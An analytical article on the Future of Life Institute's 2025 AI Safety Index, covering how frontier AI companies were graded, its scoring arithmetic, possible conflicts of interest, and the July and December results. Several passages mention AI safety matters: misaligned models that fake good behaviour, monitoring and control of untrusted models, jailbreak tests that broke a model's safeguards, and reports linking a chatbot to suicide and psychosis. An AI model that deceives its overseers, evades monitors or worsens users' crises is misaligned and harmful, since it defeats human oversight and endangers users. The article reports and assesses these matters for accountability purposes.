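# The Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index: how frontier AI companies were graded

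## What the index is and how a grade is calculated

The AI Safety Index is a report card on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the index, and outside experts decide the grades. No company scored above C+ overall in either 2025 edition (July and December). None scored above D for existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks, including loss of control, from future AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

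The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014 and became widely known through a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on advanced AI development. The letter's endorsers included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook (Future of Life Institute, 2024). Both later graded companies for the index. In October 2025, FLI issued a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until people can control it and the public supports it. FLI cited that statement in its press release for the December edition of the index.

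FLI's case for grading rests on incentives. Competition can push companies into a race to the bottom in which they put profit before safety, according to the two-page summary of the July edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Outsiders cannot easily tell a careful company from a careless one, so companies gain little from being careful. A public grade is supposed to make the difference visible. Max Tegmark, FLI's president and an MIT professor, argues similarly in Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* (2025) that even well-meaning companies have reason to rush a product out before a rival does. Tegmark also thinks the industry has begun to take the index more seriously. Survey responses give that some support, since three of seven companies answered FLI's survey in July and five of eight did in December. But the index gives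 credit for answering, and answering a survey is a much smaller step than changing how a company tests its models.

The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024*, appeared in December 2024 and graded six companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, got the highest grade, a C (2.13 on a scale where an A is 4.0). Google DeepMind (1.55) and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT (1.32), both got a D+. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, got a D (1.11), Elon Musk's xAI a D- (0.75) and Meta an F (0.65). The best grade for existential safety was Anthropic's D+. That edition used 42 indicators, each a single practice or result on which FLI collects evidence. FLI cut the number to 33 in July 2025, so changes in score between those two editions partly reflect the change in indicators.

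### From evidence to letter grades

Both 2025 editions follow the same procedure. Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) first choose the indicators and the companies, selecting companies mainly by how well their models perform. The full July report, FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2025), explains that staff looked for practices that differ between companies and can be judged from public evidence. The need for public evidence excludes some important matters. For example, the index has no indicator for spending on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), because companies rarely disclose it.

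Staff then gather the companies' published model cards (the technical documents that accompany a release), research papers and policies, along with news reports and results from outside researchers. Stanford University's safety benchmarks are used in one domain, and SaferAI, a non-profit that rates risk management, supplied the analysis or the indicators for another. Staff collected material for the July edition from 24 March to 24 June 2025, and stopped collecting for the December edition on 8 November.

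Companies can add to this record through a 34-question survey about things they tend not to publish, such as whistleblowing rules, outside testing before release and internal use of new models. They had about three weeks to reply in each round, and FLI publishes the replies.

All of this goes into grading sheets, one for each of six domains.

| Domain | What reviewers judge | Example indicator | Indicators, July / December 2025 |
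|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests of current flagship models for dangerous capabilities | Human uplift trials: does the company run controlled experiments on how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task? | 6 / 6 |
| Current harms | How models and safeguards perform today | Watermarking: does the company mark AI output so that others can detect it? | 8 / 7 |
| Safety frameworks | Published policies on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and how it will respond | Risk governance: does someone clearly own each risk, with independent oversight? | 4 / 4 |
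| Existential safety | Plans and research for AI at or beyond human level | Internal monitoring and control: can the company detect a misaligned model during internal use? | 4 / 4 |
| Governance and accountability | Legal structure and protection for staff who raise concerns | Whistleblowing policy transparency: can outsiders read the policy? | 5 / 4 |
| Information sharing | Openness about products, risks and incidents | System prompt transparency: does the company publish the standing instructions it gives its models? | 6 / 10 |

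Six reviewers received the sheets in July and eight in December. Most were professors of machine learning or specialists in AI governance. They had fifteen days in the first round and ten in the second. Each reviewer graded only the domains within their expertise, giving every company a letter from A+ to F. The sheets describe fixed standards for each grade, so all the companies could in principle get an A, or all could get an F.

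Reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. One reviewer in July gave more weight to how companies treat and govern risks than to how well they understand them, reasoning that understanding matters little if nobody has the power to act on it. Another reviewer could reasonably do the opposite with the same information. FLI acknowledges that this freedom may make the grading inconsistent.

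The Future of Life Institute (FLI) averages the reviewers' letter grades and publishes the averages with some of the reviewers' comments. The December report, *AI Safety Index* (2025), states that a domain needed grades from at least three reviewers. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or a split between a B and a D.

FLI also acknowledges that its staff cannot verify what companies report, and often cannot distinguish a company that does nothing from one that acts without disclosing it. A good test earns no credit if it is not disclosed, so publishing a document is often the easiest way to improve a grade. In its July list of improvements that need "relatively modest effort", FLI advised four of the seven companies to publish their whistleblowing policies in full.

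### The arithmetic

FLI converts letter grades to numbers on the scale American universities use: A is 4.0, B is 3.0, C is 2.0, D is 1.0 and F is 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. Each domain score is the average of the reviewers' grades, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. For example, Anthropic's domain scores in July, in the order of the table, were 2.5, 2.8, 2.15, 1.0, 3.7 and 3.7, which average 2.64. The same calculation gives every other company's published overall score in both editions, to within a hundredth of a point.

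FLI's methodology doesn't state how scores are converted back into letters, but the published grades clearly point to rounding down: a score gets the highest letter whose value it reaches. For example, OpenAI's 2.2 for risk assessment in July 2025 was published as a C, although the nearest letter value is C+, at 2.3. The rule fits all 105 domain and overall scores in the two editions, except that DeepSeek's 0.85 for current harms in July 2025 is a D- in the detailed results, as the rule predicts, but a D on the summary scorecard. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the July 2026 edition, follows the same pattern, with a C for OpenAI's 2.28.

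Rounding down is a normal convention, and FLI describes the values as "grade boundaries", but the rounding affects the headline findings. Anthropic's overall scores of 2.64 and 2.67 both became C+, although they are much closer to a B-, at 2.7. Its December score of 1.22 for existential safety became a D, although it is closer to a D+. If scores were rounded to the nearest letter, "no company above C+" would have been false in both editions and "none above D" would have been false in December. The difference is small, since a B- is still mediocre and a D+ for existential safety is still very poor, but the decimals are a better guide than the letters.

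The method also tends to lower grades slightly. A reviewer's B- counts as 2.7, but the average must be at least 2.7 for the published grade to be a B-. If two reviewers give a B- and a third gives a C+, the average is 2.57 and the published grade is C+.

Each domain counts for one sixth of the total, so a company that goes from zero to a D in one domain gains 0.17 overall. The gain can be much smaller, because an F covers scores from 0 up to 0.7. OpenAI's F for existential safety in July was a 0.67, and raising it to a D would have added less than 0.06 overall. Equal weighting also lets high grades in some domains offset a low one. A company with no plan for existential safety, the risk that most concerns FLI, could score zero in that domain and still average 3.33, a B+, if it had straight As in the other five.

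Individual indicators carry very different weights for the same reason. In December, information sharing and existential safety each counted for a sixth of the grade, but the first had ten indicators and the second had four. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain evenly, one existential safety indicator counted two and a half times as much as one on information sharing.

A single reviewer can also change a company's overall grade. If three people grade a domain and one of them raises a company by a full letter, such as from C to B, its overall score rises by just under 0.06. In December, Anthropic missed a B- by less than 0.03.

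### Can a campaign group run a fair report card?

FLI picks the indicators, compiles the evidence and invites the graders. This gives a lot of control to an organisation with strong views on AI safety, and some of the indicators reward companies for agreeing with it. Companies lose marks for lobbying against AI safety laws, and since December 2025 one indicator has recorded whether a company endorses FLI's superintelligence statement.

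Few named critics have made this point. OpenAI's Jason Kwon comes closest, but he criticised a reviewer's organisation, not the index. That organisation is Encode, a youth-led group that lobbies for AI regulation, and its president, Sneha Revanur, has sat on every panel. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode in 2025 during its court fight with Musk. According to The Decoder, Kwon said that Encode had sided with Musk and that OpenAI was looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, according to a news report quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*. When Time sought comment from the six companies graded in the index's first edition, five did not respond and the magazine could not reach the sixth, Zhipu AI.

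Musk also has a history with FLI. *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015) announced the gift that paid for FLI's first research grants, and a 2022 copy of Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* lists Musk among FLI's advisers. FLI received a much larger gift in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million, according to InfluenceWatch, a site that profiles advocacy groups. That gift still largely funds FLI, which spent $46.2 million in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page rules out donations from Big Tech or any company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. Musk's early support has not visibly helped xAI, which received a D- in 2024 and a D in both 2025 editions.

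FLI's link to Anthropic is more awkward, because Anthropic has come first every time. Jaan Tallinn, a past donor to FLI and a member of its board since its founding, led Anthropic's $124 million first funding round in 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Anthropic* entry. Anthropic also lists Tallinn among the investors in its second round. An earlier version of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page named Tallinn as the one exception to its rule that donors do not influence FLI's positions. The current page describes Tallinn as one of five directors under a common conflict-of-interest policy. The published procedure gives directors no part in grading, but they govern the organisation whose staff choose the indicators.

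FLI states that it selected reviewers for "absence of conflicts of interest". That can only mean conflicts with the graded companies, because two reviewers lead organisations that FLI funds. One leads Encode, which received $250,000 (Future of Life Institute, *Encode*, 2025). The other, Russell, is president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (Surf Wiki, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI*). FLI gave that association $1.85 million in its 2024 grants (Future of Life Institute, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, 2025) and another $1.95 million in its 2025 grants (Future of Life Institute, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, 2026). These are general grants to the organisations and are unconnected with any grade.

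The reviewers also stated their opinions publicly. On the web page for the Future of Life Institute's first *AI Safety Index* (2024), David Krueger of the University of Montreal called it "horrifying" that companies whose leaders predict AI could end humanity have no strategy to prevent that. Russell suggested on the same page that the current way of building AI may never support the safety guarantees it needs.

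Several facts support the other side. The 2024 panelists were volunteers, and the 2025 methodology does not mention payment. FLI publishes the grading sheets with links to sources, so a company can identify the specific evidence it thinks is wrong. OpenAI's overall score rose from 2.10 to 2.31 in December, weeks after the dispute over the Encode subpoena became public.

The ranking probably does not depend on who sat on the panel. The current harms domain provides a rough test, since it relies most on measurements that FLI did not make. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take the top three places there in both editions, as they do overall, although in December the gap between third and fourth place was only 0.1. The level of the grades is more likely to depend on the panel, especially for existential safety, where no benchmark exists and reviewers have to decide what an adequate plan would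 look like. A panel that doubts whether current methods can make AI systems that pose existential risks safe will give every company a low grade, while a more optimistic panel might have given Cs. FLI could let readers check the panel's influence by releasing each reviewer's grades under a number instead of a name, so that anyone could drop one reviewer at a time and recalculate the averages.

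## July 2025: the grades, the reasons and the first responses

The July 2025 edition put Anthropic first again and moved OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind into second place. Six reviewers graded seven companies and finished on 9 July. Only OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai returned the company survey. The Future of Life Institute published these grades on 17 July:

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Overall |
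|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.5) | B- (2.8) | C (2.15) | D (1.0) | A- (3.7) | A- (3.7) | **C+ (2.64)** |
| OpenAI | C (2.2) | B (3.0) | C (2.0) | F (0.67) | C- (1.7) | B (3.0) | **C (2.10)** |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.8) | C+ (2.5) | D+ (1.5) | D- (0.77) | D (1.0) | B (3.0) | **C- (1.76)** |
| xAI | F (0) | D+ (1.5) | D+ (1.5) | F (0.23) | C- (1.85) | C+ (2.3) | **D (1.23)** |
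| Meta | D (1.0) | D+ (1.65) | D+ (1.5) | F (0.33) | D- (0.85) | D (1.0) | **D (1.06)** |
| Z.ai | F (0.35) | D (1.0) | F (0) | F (0) | D+ (1.35) | D (1.0) | **F (0.62)** |
| DeepSeek | F (0) | D- (0.85) | F (0) | F (0) | D+ (1.35) | F (0) | **F (0.37)** |

Governance and information sharing account for more than four fifths of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. In the other four domains, Anthropic averages 2.11 and OpenAI 1.97. Reviewers liked Anthropic's legal structure. It is a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose alongside profit, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company will eventually choose most of its board. Reviewers also gave Anthropic credit for partly endorsing SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and for opposing a federal attempt to override state AI laws. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta lost marks for lobbying against safety laws.

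### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Reviewers credited only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with substantive dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause large-scale harm. All three published numerical results on biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Anthropic devoted 36 of the 122 pages in its Claude 4 document to these risks. OpenAI devoted 16 pages to them for its o3 model, and Google DeepMind devoted eight for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

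The other four companies offered very little. Meta said that experts had tested whether Llama 4 could help with weapons, but it gave no results. DeepSeek's 22-page technical report on its R1 model had nothing on safety testing, and FLI staff found no model card for xAI's Grok 3. Z.ai had one page on ordinary safety tests.

Anthropic and OpenAI also tested versions of their models without safety training. This matters because a model that refuses to answer can look harmless even if it has dangerous knowledge, and a determined user may get around the refusal. Google DeepMind didn't mention testing such a version, and FLI advised it to publish results from one.

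Anthropic was the only company to report a human uplift trial. Most of the other tests measure what a model can do by marking its answers to questions or tasks, but not how much it helps someone who already has a search engine. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons. One group could use only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

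The trial measured the difference the model makes, which is what people worry about. But the groups were so small that only a large effect would show up clearly, and writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. A single trial of this kind is a good start but fairly weak evidence.

The leader in risk assessment still got only a C+. Under the grading scale, a B requires "high confidence" that the company's tests would detect dangerous capabilities. Reviewers complained that companies rarely explain why a given test is informative about a given risk. None of the seven companies had commissioned outsiders to check its evaluations. OpenAI had five outside groups test o3 before release, but it told FLI in the survey that non-disclosure agreements covered their findings from that period. OpenAI also had the final say on what its published report included.

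One reviewer gave Anthropic the highest score of any company in this domain, but still had "very low confidence" that companies were catching dangerous capabilities in time. The scale assigns a D to low confidence, so unless this reviewer gave Anthropic a D or worse, the grade was partly a comparison with competitors, which fixed standards were supposed to prevent.

For the safety frameworks domain, reviewers worked from an assessment by the non-profit SaferAI, which scored Anthropic's framework at 36%, OpenAI's at 34%, Meta's at 26%, Google DeepMind's at 22% and xAI's at 19%. The panel's main criticisms were that the frameworks cover a narrow set of risks and lack outside oversight. No company had set a concrete, externally verifiable threshold for pausing development.

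### How OpenAI passed Google DeepMind

In FLI's press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, Hardin (2025) attributed OpenAI's rise partly to better transparency, a public whistleblowing policy and the information it shared for the index. The domain scores suggest this explains only part of the rise. The two companies tied on information sharing, even though OpenAI returned the survey and Google DeepMind did not. Governance, which includes whistleblowing, accounted for about a third of OpenAI's lead. Excluding both domains, OpenAI would still lead by 1.97 to 1.64.

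Some of that remaining lead comes from measured performance. On HarmBench, which tests whether models resist attempts to extract harmful answers, o3 scored 0.98 out of 1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.65.

OpenAI was the only company in the index to have published its full whistleblowing policy by July 2025, but it did so after a scandal, and the others had faced less pressure. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to cancel the vested shares of former staff who criticised it. OpenAI removed the clauses, said it had never used them, and later published the policy. Of the other companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had published fragments of their policies, xAI had described its policy only in the survey, and DeepSeek and Z.ai had disclosed nothing.

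FLI argues that companies should publish their whistleblowing policies because employees are often the first to notice a dangerous model or a skipped test, and because a private policy can hide restrictive terms. The request has precedent, since Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens already publish information about their whistleblowing systems.

FLI staff also scored the quality of each policy on 29 items, each from 0 to 10. OpenAI averaged 3.56, Anthropic and Meta 2.44, xAI 2.32 and Google DeepMind 1.54, while DeepSeek and Z.ai got zero. ISO 37002, the international guideline FLI used as its benchmark, averaged 8.35. Staff gave no points where they had no information, so a low score can mean either a bad policy or an unpublished one.

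xAI got 10 out of 10 for not letting confidentiality agreements block safety complaints, although the only evidence FLI listed about its policy was xAI's own unverified survey response. In the same survey, xAI said that its investigators need management approval to open a case and that staff cannot report anonymously.

### Existential safety

Existential safety produced the lowest grades in the index and the most quoted finding. The domain has four indicators:

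- **Existential safety strategy:** whether the company has published a credible plan for controlling AI at or beyond human level, and for governing it afterwards.
- **Internal monitoring and control:** whether it has systems to catch a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, while staff are using it inside the company.
- **Technical AI safety research:** how much relevant research it publishes.
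- **Support for external research:** whether it gives outside researchers money, mentoring or deep access to its models.

An A on the grading scale requires "strong quantitative guarantees" against catastrophic risks from superintelligent AI. A strategy gets a B if it is very likely to prevent catastrophe, a C if it is likely to, a D if it "may", and an F if it is unlikely to work or makes the risk worse.

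Anthropic (D, 1.0) had several documents but no single plan. In an essay on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, chief executive Dario Amodei set a goal of using it to detect most model problems by 2027. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, proposed surrounding early human-level systems with many independent checks, so that if one missed a misaligned model, another would catch it. In its safety framework, Anthropic also promised that once AI could fully automate the work of junior researchers, it would write a case for why its models were safe from misalignment. Reviewers praised Anthropic's research on models that fake good behaviour, but they thought the company relied too heavily on interpretability, which is still a young field.

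Google DeepMind (D-, 0.77) had the most detailed plan, a technical report of about 80,000 words from April 2025. It describes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train models well, using AI to help humans judge work too complex for them to check alone. The second is to treat the model as an untrusted insider in case training fails, restricting its access and having a separate AI watch for harmful actions. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) presented the report as a call for long-term safety planning at a time when much of the industry was focused on moving fast.

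The report's limits probably hurt its grade. It calls itself a roadmap, not a solution, and leaves superintelligence outside its scope. Yet it also sees no fundamental barrier that would keep AI at human level, according to a passage quoted by The Decoder, and treats more powerful systems as a serious possibility. The grading scale covers superintelligent AI, so even a very good plan for human-level systems would not fully meet it.

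OpenAI (F, 0.67) had published broad principles, such as layering several safeguards and learning from gradual releases. In 2023 it set up a "Superalignment" team to build an automated researcher that would work on controlling superintelligence, but it disbanded the team in 2024 after both leaders left. One reviewer wrote that OpenAI had lost most of its researchers in this area. Meta mainly argued that openly released models are safer because more people can inspect them. xAI had only a draft safety framework. FLI staff found no strategy document from DeepSeek or Z.ai.

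The staff found no internal monitoring safeguards in place at any company. Google DeepMind had an early sketch of an automated monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI had a list of possible measures. Some companies may have been doing more in private, so secrecy could have lowered their scores more on this indicator than on any other.

Reviewers gave several reasons for grading no higher than a D. One wrote that "none of the companies has anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for the AI they expect to build within the decade. No company had estimated how likely its strategy was to succeed. Another reviewer argued that developers should have to show that risks are below an acceptable level, and that none had a plan to do so.

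To earn a higher grade, a company would have needed to meet many of the requirements on FLI's grading sheet. These include clear criteria for halting development, a demonstrated ability to detect misaligned models, and a protocol for responding to serious warning signs. The sheet also lists security against state hackers and ways to stop insiders from using a superintelligent system to seize political power.

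FLI's simpler advice to every company was to publish a first concrete plan, "however imperfect". Google DeepMind's result suggests that this would not raise a company's score much, since its very long report and 28 safety papers left it only 0.1 ahead of OpenAI. The scale rewards a plan that is likely to work, and publishing an imperfect one would mainly give reviewers something to criticise.

The companies have a stronger case than their grades suggest. Nobody knows how to give quantitative guarantees about a superintelligent system, so no university or government could meet the standard for an A either. A detailed plan for systems that don't yet exist could also be wrong in ways that only experience would reveal. Google DeepMind's approach is to make safeguards work on current models, then check them again at each new level of capability. Bowman argued that even without new breakthroughs,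 layered checks could remove almost all the risk of unknowingly giving misaligned, roughly human-level systems the chance to cause severe harm.

Some of the companies had also contributed to safety research. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI produced 72 of the 78 safety papers in the count given to reviewers, including 32 from Anthropic. Anthropic and Google DeepMind supplied many mentors to a training programme for independent safety researchers, and Anthropic had given one outside researcher the same model access as an employee.

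Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit, said of Google DeepMind's report that AGI is too loosely defined for rigorous scientific evaluation (Fortune, 2025). If so, reviewers grading plans for AGI also can't estimate very precisely whether a plan "may" work or is "likely" to.

The disagreement is mostly about who has the burden of proof. In City AM's *AI giants ‘fundamentally unprepared’ for dangers of human level intelligence*, FLI's Max Tegmark compared the situation to opening a huge nuclear plant in New York City next week with no plan to prevent a meltdown. On that view, a company that doesn't know how to make the technology safe has no excuse for building it. If companies are instead graded on whether they are making a reasonable effort under uncertainty, Anthropic and Google DeepMind deserve much better than a D.

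FLI's scale uses the first test, so the grades are good evidence that no company had a plan likely to work for superintelligence. Bowman and Google DeepMind's researchers largely conceded this in their own documents. The grades don't measure relative effort well, since Anthropic, with 32 papers, scored only one grade point higher than DeepSeek, which had none.

### Google DeepMind's reply and the disclosure objection

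Google DeepMind gave the fullest public response. A spokesperson told TIME that the "recent reports" did not take into account all of the company's safety efforts or all industry benchmarks, and that its approach "extends well beyond what's captured". The reports were the index and SaferAI's separate ratings, published the same day. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) repeated part of the statement. Anthropic did not immediately respond to TIME's request for comment.

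Google DeepMind named no missing project or benchmark in its statement, and it had not used the survey to describe its unpublished work. Its complaint about benchmarks still has some merit. One of the security tests in the grading sheets, by researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania, used the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. Another, a public contest to break AI agents, included no Gemini model. But the Cisco test also used older models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so it doesn't seem to have put Google at a particular disadvantage.

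The broader objection is that the index measures disclosure more than safety. FLI partly concedes this, admitting that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. Google, for example, released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a public preview and published a six-page model card three weeks later, according to Fortune (2025). In August, British lawmakers complained that the card had no substantive detail on outside testing and that Google would not confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part. The longer card that FLI used mentioned outside testers but did not describe their work, so the reviewers had no way to know how good the testing was.

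This objection is much stronger for internal monitoring than for outside testing. A monitor that catches a misaligned model is useful whether or not anyone has heard of it. Outside testing exists largely so that the public doesn't have to trust the developer, and a secret test can't achieve that, however good it is.

Openness also had a limited effect on grades. Anthropic got an A- for information sharing without returning the survey. Z.ai returned it and got a D, the same grade as Meta, which did not. xAI told FLI that it had commissioned no outside tests of Grok 3 before release and had no formal risk management requirements for using new models internally. It got a C+ for information sharing and an F for risk assessment, which seems fair because it was open about how little it did.

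A lack of public information sometimes helped a company's score. DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 1.35 for governance, ahead of Google DeepMind (1.0) and Meta (0.85), although FLI staff had found no whistleblowing policy at either Chinese company and no public information on their lobbying. Google DeepMind and Meta scored lower because they had well-documented records of opposing regulation and of alleged retaliation against employees.

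### The Chinese companies

FLI described its method as "rather Western-centric". The method rewards self-governance and information sharing, which are less common in Chinese corporate culture, and staff may have missed evidence that was not in English. FLI also argued that Chinese companies have less reason to regulate themselves because the state already regulates them. Public AI services in China must pass a government-supervised security assessment, and providers must report certain incidents to the authorities. FLI tried to correct for the Western focus in the December edition.

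The two domains that FLI's explanation refers to did not cause the failing grades, although the bias is real. Without information sharing, DeepSeek's overall score would be 0.44 and Z.ai's 0.54, both still Fs. Removing governance as well would lower both scores, because it was each company's highest-scoring domain.

DeepSeek's and Z.ai's low grades came mostly from risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety. DeepSeek scored zero in all three, and Z.ai scored only 0.35 in risk assessment. Chinese regulation does not obviously replace company work in these areas. An early draft of the national standard that companies use to prepare for the government's assessment mentioned frontier risks, but the version current in July 2025 did not. Z.ai failed the safety frameworks domain even though it had promised at an international summit in Seoul to publish such a framework.

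The current harms grades are easier to dispute. Four of the five outside benchmarks and security tests had no result for Z.ai. On the fifth, TrustLLM, its model tied for first place with Claude 4 Opus. DeepSeek's R1 scored slightly higher than Grok 3 on all three benchmarks that covered both models, yet DeepSeek got a D- and xAI a D+. Part of the reason is that DeepSeek releases its full model weights, which lets anyone remove the safety training. The Cisco test also broke through R1's safeguards on every prompt, but xAI may have done better simply because nobody ran the same attack on Grok.

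## December 2025: changed methods, new grades and company responses

The December 2025 edition kept the top three companies in the same order and added an eighth, Alibaba Cloud, which makes the Qwen models. These are the grades:

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
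| Anthropic | B (3.18) | C+ (2.43) | C+ (2.65) | D (1.22) | B- (2.82) | A- (3.74) | **C+ (2.67)** |
| OpenAI | B (3.00) | C- (1.77) | C+ (2.55) | D (1.00) | C+ (2.54) | B (3.00) | **C+ (2.31)** |
| Google DeepMind | C+ (2.68) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.45) | D (1.15) | C- (1.80) | C (2.28) | **C (2.08)** |
| xAI | D (1.18) | F (0.57) | D+ (1.50) | F (0.40) | D (1.20) | C (2.20) | **D (1.17)** |
| Z.ai | D+ (1.50) | D (1.00) | D- (0.88) | F (0.33) | D (1.08) | C- (1.92) | **D (1.12)** |
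| Meta | D (1.18) | D+ (1.33) | D+ (1.62) | F (0.33) | D (1.28) | D- (0.85) | **D (1.10)** |
| DeepSeek | D (1.00) | D+ (1.67) | F (0.55) | F (0) | D (1.14) | C- (1.74) | **D (1.02)** |
| Alibaba Cloud | D (1.00) | D+ (1.43) | F (0.55) | F (0) | D+ (1.34) | D+ (1.54) | **D- (0.98)** |

xAI stayed fourth, Z.ai rose from sixth to fifth, Meta fell from fifth to sixth, and DeepSeek stayed seventh. These places don't mean much, because only 0.19 points separate fourth from eighth, and 0.02 separate Z.ai from Meta. The gap between third and fourth is about 0.9. Sabina Nong, an AI safety investigator at FLI, spoke of "two clusters of companies" in The American Bazaar, and the scores clearly support that.

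### What FLI changed

The Future of Life Institute says it kept the indicators largely the same so that readers could compare editions. It also lists several changes:

- Two reviewers joined the six from July: Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- FLI dropped two tests of resistance to attack, by Cisco and the UK's AI Security Institute, because it could not repeat them on newer models. It replaced them with a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. These measure, for example, whether a model lies under pressure and whether it refuses dangerous questions about viruses.
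- Three new indicators record whether a company has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the safety commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, and FLI's own statement on superintelligence.
- Reviewers scored the safety frameworks themselves. They used SaferAI's list of criteria, but not its ratings.
- The grading sheets now include notes on Chinese regulation and on what the EU code asks of companies.

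FLI made two more changes that it doesn't mention in its account of its method. It moved the lobbying indicator from governance to information sharing, and it rewrote the grading scales. In July, for example, a B for existential safety required a strategy "very likely" to prevent catastrophe, but in December the strategy only had to be "likely" to do so.

### How much of the change came from the companies?

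Subtracting the July scores from the December scores gives these changes:

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.68 | -0.37 | +0.50 | +0.22 | -0.88 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| OpenAI | +0.80 | -1.23 | +0.55 | +0.33 | +0.84 | 0 | +0.21 |
| Google DeepMind | +0.88 | -0.40 | +0.95 | +0.38 | +0.80 | -0.72 | +0.32 |
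| xAI | +1.18 | -0.93 | 0 | +0.17 | -0.65 | -0.10 | -0.06 |
| Meta | +0.18 | -0.32 | +0.12 | 0 | +0.43 | -0.15 | +0.04 |
| Z.ai | +1.15 | 0 | +0.88 | +0.33 | -0.27 | +0.92 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek | +1.00 | +0.82 | +0.55 | 0 | -0.21 | +1.74 | +0.65 |
| Average | +0.84 | -0.35 | +0.51 | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.25 | +0.24 |

The safety frameworks scores help show the effect of the changed method, because two of the frameworks stayed the same. Anthropic's framework dates from 14 May 2025 and OpenAI's from 15 April, early enough for both to count in the July edition. Neither company issued a new version before December, yet Anthropic's score rose by 0.50 and OpenAI's by 0.55. xAI replaced its draft with a finished framework, but its score did not change. About half a point of the increase in this domain therefore probably came from new graders and a new scale. Google DeepMind gained 0.95, and its September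 update, which added harmful manipulation as a risk, may account for the rest.

All seven risk assessment scores also rose, although reviewers graded Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek on the same flagship models as in July. Risk assessment and safety frameworks together account for 0.22 of the 0.24 average rise in overall scores. An overall rise of that size is therefore weak evidence that a company behaved better.

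Moving the lobbying indicator out of the governance domain also raised some companies' scores there and lowered others'. Anthropic, which had gained from the indicator in July, fell by 0.88. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had lost marks on it, all rose.

Some of the remaining changes reflect FLI having more information about the companies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not answer the survey in July but did this time. FLI's average score for the quality of Google's whistleblowing policy then rose from 1.54 out of 10 to 4.9, the highest of any company, and Anthropic's rose from 2.44 to 4.7. These scores may have risen without a change in either company's policy.

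xAI's governance score fell partly because of old news. The company had given up its status as a benefit corporation in May 2024. It was still claiming that status in court a year later, and the change became public only after the July edition.

### OpenAI's rise and its fall in current harms

OpenAI's overall score gained 0.14 from governance, 0.13 from risk assessment, 0.09 from safety frameworks and just under 0.06 from existential safety. Information sharing did not change it, and current harms lowered it by 0.21.

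Some of the gains reflect real changes. Nine outside groups tested GPT-5 before release, compared with five for o3, and one of them, the evaluator METR, published its own full report. OpenAI also finished restructuring in October 2025. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit kept control. Earlier plans would have ended that control, and one reviewer called the result "not optimal" but "far better than expected".

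The score for current harms fell from 3.00 to 1.77 after reports linked ChatGPT to cases of suicide and psychosis. FLI advised OpenAI to do more to prevent both, and to "act less adversarially toward alleged victims". In a comment published by FLI, Tegan Maharaj, a reviewer from HEC Montréal, condemned chatbots that encourage children to kill themselves.

The grading sheet for current harms has no indicator for suicide or psychosis, so these cases may not have caused the drop. The sheet covers four sets of benchmarks, as well as protection against users removing safety training, watermarking and privacy. GPT-5 came first on both of Stanford's benchmarks and second on the Center for AI Safety's, but tied for last on TrustLLM. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than GPT-5 on three of the four, yet Google DeepMind got a higher grade than OpenAI. Google's watermarks may explain part of this, since OpenAI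 does not watermark text.

Reviewers may well have drawn on what they knew from the news, which would be reasonable because a chatbot that worsens a mental health crisis is a clear example of current harm. But if they did, FLI should have put that evidence on the sheet, where OpenAI could dispute it and every company would face the same question.

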